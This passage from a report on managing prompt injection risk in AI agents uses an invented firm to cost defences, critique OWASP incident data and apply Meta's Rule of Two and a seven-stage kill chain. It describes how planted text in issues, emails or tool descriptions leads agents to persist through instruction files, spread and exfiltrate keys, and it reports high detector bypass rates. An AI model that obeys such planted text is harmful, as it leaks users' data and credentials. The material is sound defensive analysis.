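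The survey and the incident data both have weaknesses. About 29 people answered the survey, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, refers to the judgement of "hundreds of practitioners". Three language models sorted the incident records into 20 categories. Their prompt injection labels were right 93% of the time, but their labels for weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that agents search by meaning, were right only 13% of the time. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct for such errors. For three risks, including vector stores, they relied on the survey alone because they couldn't estimate how many incidents the language models had missed.

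The paper also describes the expert ranking as robust, because four newer models classified the incidents no better and the incident ranking correlated strongly with human labels (0.918, where 1 is a perfect match). Those checks support the incident ranking, but they can't support the expert vote because it didn't involve a classifier.

The records themselves are a bigger problem. Of the 6,639 classified incidents, 6,297 (95%) came from software vulnerability databases, which record flaws whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. EchoLeak has an entry even though there is no evidence of a victim. The corpus is therefore closer to a count of published flaws than of losses, and a firm can't use it to find out how often injection causes harm.

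### Why so few injections are on record

OWASP attributes the low count to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The explanation is plausible for unsophisticated attacks, which filters do stop. It is less convincing for determined attackers, because adaptive attacks easily beat published defences. It also doesn't fit well with a corpus of mostly vulnerability records, since researchers can still find and publish flaws when attacks are blocked. Most importantly, the same explanation would fit any risk with a low count, so it needs independent evidence.

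Under-reporting could produce the same pattern. Vendors can fix a hosted agent without publishing anything, as apparently happened after Guan's attacks on three coding agents. A victim may also never learn that a planted email caused a leak. But under-reporting would explain the ranking only if it affected injection more than the other risks.

The labels may also undercount injections. The models gave each incident a single category, but injection is a cause and several other categories are consequences. If planted text makes an assistant leak a file, "prompt injection" and "sensitive information disclosure" are both reasonable labels. Lambros and Wilson report that their classifier did poorly at separating injection from the exposure of hidden context, such as system prompts, because many incidents involve both. When they classified a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents, they reproduced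 only 26% of the original labels.

Finally, practitioners may overestimate the risk of injection. Lambros and Wilson mention that voters can be influenced by what they have read recently and by the previous year's list, which injection also topped. Misinformation showed the opposite disagreement, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. If the incident record is accurate about misinformation, voters badly misjudged that risk and could have misjudged injection too.

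These explanations predict different results in data that somebody could collect.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence prevents incidents | Attempts and losses on well-defended and poorly defended agents | Similar numbers of attempts, but far fewer losses on the well-defended agents |
| Under-reporting | Confidential investigations at a random sample of firms | Injection makes up a larger share of incidents than in public databases |
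| Classification by consequence | The same records, relabelled with separate fields for cause and result | Many leaks and unwanted actions began with an injection |
| Overestimated risk | Attempts and losses on poorly defended agents with thorough monitoring | Few attempts and few losses |

Relabelling would be the easiest place to start because the records already exist. A random sample of 400 incidents from the data-leak and excessive-agency categories would be enough to estimate the share that began with an injection to within about five percentage points. More than one of the explanations may be true. Until someone collects the data, injection's first place on the OWASP list is good evidence that practitioners worry about it, but weak evidence of how often it causes losses.

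The same caution applies to a firm's own incident log. An empty log is no reason to lower a rating unless the firm has measured how often it notices attacks. For example, if a firm eventually notices one injection loss in five and has suffered five losses, there is still a 33% chance (0.8^5) that its log is empty.

### Ratings without tests behind them

Published ratings of whole products are tempting to copy into an inventory. Maloyan and Namiot rate five coding assistants:

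| Assistant | Indirect injection | Protocol attacks | Attacks on code understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Gemini CLI | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| GitHub Copilot | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Codex CLI | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Cursor | High | High | High | Critical |

There is no stated rule for combining the three ratings into the overall one. Counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 gives totals of 4, 5, 7, 7 and 9, which would fit the overall order. But several other rules would fit it too, and the table doesn't show what rating an assistant with a total of 6 would get. The overall rating also hides the fact that Claude Code, which is "low" overall, is "medium" for indirect injection, the kind of attack that most of the invented firm's rows describe.

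The ratings are based on product settings and earlier studies. Cursor is rated critical partly because users can turn on automatic approval and because it loads instruction files without checking them. Claude Code is rated low partly because it asks for confirmation before using tools. Copilot's rating depends partly on the settings-file flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2025. Maloyan and Namiot give no reasons for the ratings of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They say they ran no replication experiments, so the ratings don't measure how often an attack on any of the five tools would succeed.

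Other details in the paper are hard to reconcile. The abstract and the list of contributions give different numbers of defences (18 and 12) and of attack techniques. The abstract dates the 78 studies to 2021–2026, but the search covered only January 2024 to December 2025. The paper also states that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but the table has only five platforms, and it would take at least 11 to produce that percentage.

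One of their other tables lists how often adaptive attacks bypassed six detectors. They credit the results to Nasr and colleagues, so readers can check the table against that source.

| Detector | Bypass rate in the later table | Bypass rate in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 93% | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | 89% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 78% | Above 90% |
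| TaskTracker | 85% | Not among the 12 defences |
| Instruction detection | 82% | Not among the 12 defences |

Two of the six rows are consistent with the original, two contradict it, and two have no counterpart in it. The general message still holds, since attackers beat all four detectors that appear in both. But a firm choosing between PIGuard and Model Armor would rank them in the wrong order, and a firm that used TaskTracker would record a test that the cited study didn't run.

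The table of assistants is still useful as a checklist. A team can find out whether its own assistant allows automatic approval, isolates third-party tools, checks instruction files before loading them, and restricts outgoing connections. The answers belong in the inventory as facts about the team's configuration. If the team has no better rating, it can enter the published one as provisional, with "argued from settings, untested" in the evidence column.

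### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who didn't build the inventory can find most of these problems in a few days. The reviewer at the invented firm makes four checks, and the results below are also invented.

1. **Re-rate a sample blind.** The reviewer gets the evidence for each row without the existing ratings. With only eight rows, the firm has all of them re-rated for harm, and the reviewer agrees with the owners on five. Given how often each side used each level, chance alone would produce 37.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.40. The reviewer rated both of the support agent's channels serious rather than limited, which wouldn't change any deadline. But the reviewer also rated tool descriptions serious rather than severe, which would move the deadline from today to two weeks. The firm keeps "severe" because its definition already covers stolen access keys, and it attaches the definitions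 to the rating form. It also makes clear that harm means the harm from one successful attack, which keeps the support agent's channels at "limited".

2. **Trace a rating to its test.** The reviewer picks a row, finds the raw results and repeats the calculation, checking that the model, tools and defences are still the ones tested. For shared files, the arithmetic is correct, but the figure of ten attempts a month turns out to be the number of files that suppliers normally upload. Nothing stops an attacker from uploading more. With 50 files, the chance of an uncaught success would rise from 26.3% to 78.2%, and the row would need fixing within two weeks. The owner sets a limit of ten files a month for each supplier, so the rating can stand.

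3. **Attack a row marked safe.** Mistakes in safe-looking rows last longest, because nobody schedules work on them. The tester should be someone who didn't build the defence, and should be free to change the attack after each failure. None of the firm's rows is "blocked by design" or "removed", so the reviewer chooses ticket text, which has the lowest priority. The obvious target is the limit of 20 tickets per customer. If the tester can open even one extra account, the monthly chance of at least one success rises from 33.2% to 55.4%, and exploitability should be high instead of medium.

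4. **Look for missing rows.** The reviewer lists an agent's channels without seeing the inventory, then compares the two lists. Suppose one list has 20 channels, the other has 18, and 15 appear on both. If the two people worked independently, the total is roughly 20 × 18 ÷ 15, or 24. Together they have found 23, so about one is still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both people are likely to overlook the same obscure channels, such as file names and commit messages. Searching the logs of what the model received is the best way to find those.

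## Choosing defences across several agents

The invented firm can rank the rows of its inventory, but it pays for controls, such as an approval step, a filter or a limit on network access. One control can reduce the loss from several rows. Two controls can also reduce the same loss, in which case the second adds less than it would alone. If each row's owner picked the best defence for that row, the firm could easily pay twice for the same protection.

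To compare controls, the firm first puts the loss from each row into money:

yearly loss = attempts a year × success rate × (1 − share caught in time) × loss per success

The result is an expected loss, which is an average over many possible years, not a forecast for any one year. The success and detection rates come from the firm's own tests. The number of attempts is the firm's estimate of how many all attackers together will make in a year, whereas the exploitability ratings used the most that one determined attacker could make in a month. For example, a tool's publisher could send five poisoned descriptions in a month, but the firm expects one a year. The attempt counts and losses below are invented.

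| Channel | Attempts a year | Success rate | Caught in time | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | 200 | 2% | 50% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Calendar invitations | 20 | 5% | 20% | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Shared files | 10 | 4% | 25% | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Issue text | 50 | 1% | 40% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Repository instruction files | 5 | 10% | 20% | $200,000 | $80,000 |
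| Third-party tool descriptions | 1 | 25% | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Ticket text | 500 | 2% | 50% | $500 | $2,500 |
| Attachments | 100 | 6% | 50% | $500 | $1,500 |

The losses total $246,000 a year, of which the coding agent accounts for $180,000. Attachments have the third-highest success rate but the lowest loss, because a successful attack costs only $500. Issue text has the lowest success rate and the second-highest loss.

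This order also differs from the one in the firm's decision tree, where tool descriptions had the earliest deadline. For the tree, the firm assumed that an attacker was already trying, which suits a decision about how long a weakness can stay open. The yearly loss also depends on how often attackers try, which matters more for a budget.

### Four controls and eight rows

The firm considers four controls. The percentages are shares of the loss that remains with today's defences. The costs are yearly and include staff time.

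- **Outgoing-mail approval** costs $15,000. An employee approves each message that the mail assistant wants to send outside the firm.
- **Network and credential limits** cost $40,000. The coding agent can connect only to approved addresses, and its access keys expire quickly and open one repository each.
- **An input filter** costs $30,000. It scans everything that the three agents read.
- **Refund approval** costs $10,000. An employee approves each refund, and each reply containing order details, before it goes out.

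| Channel | Mail approval | Network and credential limits | Input filter | Refund approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | 80% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Calendar invitations | 80% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Shared files | 80% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Issue text | 0 | 90% | 30% | 0 |
| Repository instruction files | 0 | 90% | 30% | 0 |
| Third-party tool descriptions | 0 | 90% | 30% | 0 |
| Ticket text | 0 | 0 | 30% | 90% |
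| Attachments | 0 | 0 | 30% | 90% |

Refund approval has to cover replies as well as refunds. The overnight check already stops nine in ten false refunds, so most of the support attacks that still get through disclose other customers' orders.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives an example of similar limits. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Repository rules should block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach production. Such limits have to name particular files and addresses. Maloyan and Namiot point out that Claude Code skills specify which types of tool the agent may use but not what it may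 use them on, so a skill with permission to read can read any file.

The firm can now work out what each control saves, first alone and then with the limits already in place.

| Control | Cost | Saving alone | Net alone | Saving after the limits | Net after the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and credential limits | $40,000 | $162,000 | $122,000 | | |
| Input filter | $30,000 | $73,800 | $43,800 | $25,200 | −$4,800 |
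| Mail approval | $15,000 | $49,600 | $34,600 | $49,600 | $34,600 |
| Refund approval | $10,000 | $3,600 | −$6,400 | $3,600 | −$6,400 |

The limits rank first because they cut the total loss from $246,000 to $84,000. Once they are in place, the filter is no longer worth buying, since a 30% cut to the remaining loss would save $25,200, which is less than the filter costs. The filter was the second-best control on its own, but most of its value came from stopping coding attacks that the limits now stop. Mail approval keeps its full value because it doesn't overlap with the limits. Refund approval costs more than the support agent's entire yearly loss of $4,000.

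The firm buys the limits and mail approval. They cost $55,000 and leave an expected loss of $34,400, for a total of $89,400. Four controls allow only 16 combinations, so the firm can check them all, and none has a lower total. With more controls, it could choose the best one, recalculate the rest and repeat, but that shortcut can leave it with a control it no longer needs. If the limits took a year to build, for example, the firm would reasonably buy the filter in the meantime, but it should not sign a three-year contract.

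Multiplying the remaining shares assumes that the controls stop attacks independently. Under that assumption, the filter still catches 30% of the coding attacks that get past the limits. If it catches only crude attacks that the limits would have stopped anyway, its saving falls from $25,200 to $19,800. The 30% figure is also doubtful for email, because the firm's existing mail filter may already catch much the same messages. If the new filter added nothing for email, its net saving when used alone would be $31,800, less than that of mail approval.

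### How far the estimates can move

Of all its estimates, the firm has the least evidence for the number of attempted attacks. If the coding agent faced a tenth of the expected attacks, its yearly loss would be $18,000. The limits, the best control in the table, would then save $16,200 but cost $40,000. They break even at about a quarter of the expected number of attacks.

The table shows how some other changes affect the decision. Each "yes" means the control saves more than it costs. The filter's column assumes the firm has already bought the other controls that meet this test.

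| Change to the estimates | Limits | Mail approval | Filter | Refund approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A tenth of the attempts on the coding agent | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ten times the attempts on the mail assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coding loss of $1 million per success | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| Issue-text success rate of 0.1% or 3.6% | Yes | Yes | No | No |

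The last change varies the firm's test result across its 95% confidence interval, which puts the yearly loss from issue text between $6,000 and $216,000. The firm would buy the same controls anywhere in that range, so it can buy the limits without waiting for the larger test that the decision tree called for. That test is still useful for setting the deadline for the issue-text row.

Better attempt counts would be more useful for the budget. The firm could scan last year's issues for planted instructions. If the scan found six, and earlier tests showed that it catches 60%, the true number would be around ten instead of 50. The loss from issue text would fall to $12,000, and the limits would still save more than they cost. Attempts on instruction files and tool descriptions are too rare to estimate well from a year of logs, so the firm would have to rely on reports from similar companies.

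The choice also depends on how the firm spreads costs over time. The table treats all four costs as yearly, but most of the cost of the limits could be for installation. If the $40,000 were a single payment for three years of use, with no upkeep, the yearly cost would be about $13,300. The limits would then save more than they cost even if there were only a tenth as many attacks.

The filter's 30% is especially doubtful. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since a motivated attacker will find whatever still gets through. That seems right for someone who has chosen this firm as a target. But much of what reaches a public inbox is probably copied text sent to thousands of companies, and stopping some of it prevents losses. On its own, the filter needs to remove only 12.2% of the total loss to pay for itself. Once the limits and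 mail approval are in place, it would have to remove 87% of the remaining loss, which few people would promise.

### When an average is the wrong guide

The coding agent's yearly loss of $180,000 is based on an average of 0.9 successful attacks a year at $200,000 each. If attacks arrive independently, a given year has a 41% chance of passing without a successful attack. Two such years in a row would happen about one time in six even if the estimates were exactly right, so they would not show that the limits were a waste of money.

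With a tenth as many attempts, the chance of at least one $200,000 loss in a year is 8.6%. The limits would reduce it to 0.9%, but on average they would cost $23,800 more than they save. Insurance also costs more on average than it pays out. A large company should probably go without the limits, but a small one that couldn't survive a $200,000 loss might sensibly pay for them.

The average loss per successful attack can hide much worse outcomes. An average of $200,000 could come from 99 attacks that cost $100,000 each and one that costs $10.1 million, perhaps because the stolen keys open the firm's customer database. Half of the expected loss would then come from an attack the firm should expect about once in 110 years. Its own records would almost certainly contain no example, and the average would not help it much to decide whether it could survive one.

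For losses of this size, a firm can set a ceiling that doesn't depend on how often attacks happen. OpenAI proposes comparing deployments by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must decide independently. The invented firm could require a second person's decision before any agent takes an action that might cost more than $1 million. It should check every route to that outcome. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can stop a harmful reply, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

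### Removing a capability

A firm can also make an agent safer by taking something away from it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the best-known rule for deciding what to remove. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in any one session:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
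- **C.** It can change state (alter records, files or settings) or communicate externally.

The reasoning is that the most serious attacks need all three properties. Planted text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to have access to something valuable and then act on it or send it out. Since nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore the text, the developer removes at least one of the properties. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

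Meta adapted the idea from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, under which browser code may combine no more than two of three risks: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser programmers can switch to a language that prevents whole classes of memory errors, but no language model is comparably safe, so all of Meta's options restrict what the agent reads, reaches or does.

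The invented firm's agents all have all three properties. For each one, the rule suggests three possible changes.

| Agent | Remove A | Remove B | Remove C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Read only mail from approved senders | Block access to the inbox history and shared files | Require approval for outside mail |
| Coding agent | Read only text that developers wrote | Work in a sandbox with no real keys or private code | Block outside connections and leave changes for a person to make |
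| Support agent | Not practical, since customers write the tickets | Answer general questions without looking up orders | Draft replies and refunds for staff to send |

Meta applies the rule similarly to a hypothetical email assistant that can read a user's inbox and send messages. In its example of an internal coding agent, Meta removes A by filtering everything the agent reads by author. At the invented firm, a filter that checked only which account had filed an issue would fail, because the support agent uses a trusted internal account to file issues containing text from customers. The filter would have to trace the text to its original author, as recorded in the inventory's "who can write to it" column.

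Willison praised the rule for covering more than data theft, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it could read untrusted text and change things but had no access to private data. He argued that such an agent may still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can write and communicate only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

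The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on how a team defines "sensitive". Suppose the firm cut its support agent off from customers' orders but still let it issue refunds. A team that took B to mean only private data would count two properties and approve the agent. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the payment system is sensitive too, so the agent still has all three properties.

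Counting properties within one session also misses planted text that persists into a later session. The coding agent could read a malicious issue in a sandbox, add a line to the repository's instruction file, and follow that line the next day, when it has real keys. If the team treats its instruction files as trusted, each session counts as having only two properties. A firm using the rule should therefore count any file that an agent could have written after reading untrusted text as untrustworthy input.

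Human approval is the other weak point, and Meta itself gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Maloyan and Namiot suggest reserving approval for riskier actions so that people don't tire of it. In their scheme for coding assistants, the assistant can read project files without notifying the user, and its changes to them appear in an activity feed. It needs confirmation to run commands or use the network, and it can't access credentials. The invented firm could let routine replies to known contacts go out unchecked and ask for approval when a message has an attachment or a new recipient. That would require fewer approvals than checking everything, but an attacker who had taken over a known contact's account could still put a file's contents in a reply to that contact.

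The rule doesn't rank agents or show how much work would be lost by removing a property. The expected-loss table can help with both. Suppose the third-party tools save developers work worth $5,000 a year. Without the limits, the tools' descriptions account for a yearly loss of $40,000, so the firm should remove the tools. With the limits, that loss falls to $4,000, so keeping them is barely worthwhile. Under the decision tree, this row requires action today, so the firm can suspend the tools now and reconsider once the limits are running.

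The savings from removing a capability can also appear in another agent's rows. If 40 of the 50 yearly attempts through issue text came from customers' tickets, the support agent's ability to file issues would account for $48,000 of the coding agent's loss, 12 times the loss from the support agent's own two rows. An owner who looked only at those two rows would see no reason to remove the ability, so someone has to review the whole inventory.

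### Stopping an attack at a later stage

An attack that has entered an agent's context may still need to complete several steps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks into seven stages, adapting a model that security teams use for conventional intrusions. It uses "promptware" to mean prompts that behave like malicious software. The paper analyses 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from its table of incidents, and the third column applies the stages to the invented firm's route from tickets to the code repository.

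| Stage | Incidents | What it would mean at the firm | A control that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 | A customer's text reaches the coding agent through an issue | Input filter |
| Privilege escalation | 33 | The text persuades the model to ignore its restrictions | A more resistant model |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | The agent looks for keys and other tools | Credentials that leave less to find |
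| Persistence | 17 | The agent adds a line to the instruction file | A file that the agent cannot edit |
| Command and control | 2 | Later sessions fetch new orders from the attacker's website | Network limits |
| Lateral movement | 11 | The agent copies the text into other repositories | Keys that open one repository |
| Action on objective | 36 | The agent sends access keys to the attacker | Network limits |

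Attacks have become longer. None of the three from 2023 had more than three stages, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 had at least four. The table lists 22 attacks with four or more stages over the whole period, although the figure in the abstract is "at least twenty-one". None had more than five. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the counts are better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals usually do.

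Only the first and last stages occur in all 36 cases, and attackers can skip most of the others. For example, 19 attacks didn't use persistence, so a control on it would have made no difference to them. At the firm, the network and credential limits act on the last stage and three earlier ones, whereas the filter acts mainly on the first. This is a reason to expect more from the limits than from the filter, but the 90% and 30% in the example are assumptions the firm would have to test.

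Some controls on the middle stages are still worth having because they take little work to set up. Suppose half of the expected attacks on the instruction file would come through the coding agent. Preventing the agent from editing that file would save $40,000 a year without the limits and $4,000 with them, and either saving would justify an afternoon of setup. If the agent had nowhere else to store instructions, this would also prevent command and control as Brodt and colleagues define it, because an attacker can't keep directing an agent that retains no instructions after the session ends.

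The researchers also grade about 20 classes of defence by how hard they are to install and maintain and how they affect the agent's usefulness. Input filters are easy to install and hardly affect users, but need constant updates as new attacks appear. Sandboxes are hard to install and restrict what the agent can do, but need little maintenance. User confirmation takes moderate effort to install and little to maintain, but is somewhat inconvenient. These grades are the researchers' judgements and aren't based on measurements, but they are a useful warning that installing a filter may be only a small part of the work it requires.

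According to the same review, every defence that fully prevents a stage makes the agent noticeably less useful, including CaMeL, which protects an agent by fixing its plan before it reads untrusted text. A firm comparing such a design with the limits should account for the work the agent can no longer do. The review also found that researchers have studied the later stages much less than the first two. It lists seven classes of defence against the attacker's final action, three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. A firm that wants to stop an attack midway may therefore have to rely on ordinary access controls, which don't require a product designed for AI.

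### Release gates

A release gate is a point where someone must approve an agent before it goes into use. In its guidance for AIVSS, OWASP proposes two groups to run these gates. A governance board of senior managers decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows, where they may run, and the minimum controls for each level of risk. The board includes the heads of security, legal and privacy, and someone responsible for the business rules the agent must follow. A classification committee of security, privacy and engineering staff rates each agent as high, moderate or low risk, before launch and again after major changes.

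The rating determines how much testing the agent needs, whether it needs human approval steps, and whether the decision goes to the board or to a small release committee. Low-risk agents get a quicker route. The committee uses AIVSS scores along with its own judgement, and OWASP sets no score at which an agent becomes high risk. A gate based on scores alone would probably send almost every agent to the board, since all ten of OWASP's worked cases are rated High or Critical.

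The invented firm is too small for two committees, so it gives its head of security the final decision and sets three conditions. No row may still have a deadline of "act today". Every control the agent relies on must have passed a test on the current model and tools. The agent's owner must sign for the remaining loss, stated both as a yearly average and as the worst plausible single event.

With the limits and mail approval in place, that means $12,400 a year for the mail assistant, $18,000 for the coding agent and $4,000 for the support agent. The support agent could launch with no new control, provided staff review the issues it files for developers. The coding agent's owner has a harder decision, because the limits leave a small chance of losing $200,000 or much more.

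OWASP recommends reassessing an agent regularly, and also whenever the organisation adds a tool, model, memory store or connection to another agent, or new kinds of attack appear. It also advises assessing combinations of agents and tools, since these can create risks that no single component has. The firm's ticket-to-repository route is an example, and a committee that reviewed only the support agent could easily approve it.

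We found no documented case of an organisation ranking its agents' defences by expected loss. OWASP mentions organisations that have built up records of recurring weaknesses over several rounds of AIVSS assessment, but the passage names none of them and gives no figures. OpenAI compares deployments by the harm still possible after controls, but doesn't estimate that harm in money. Firms may do these calculations privately, since few would want to publish their estimated losses or the channels they have left open. For now, a firm that adopts the method can't compare its attempt counts or savings with anyone else's. It should record how much it expects each control to save so that it can check the estimates a year later.
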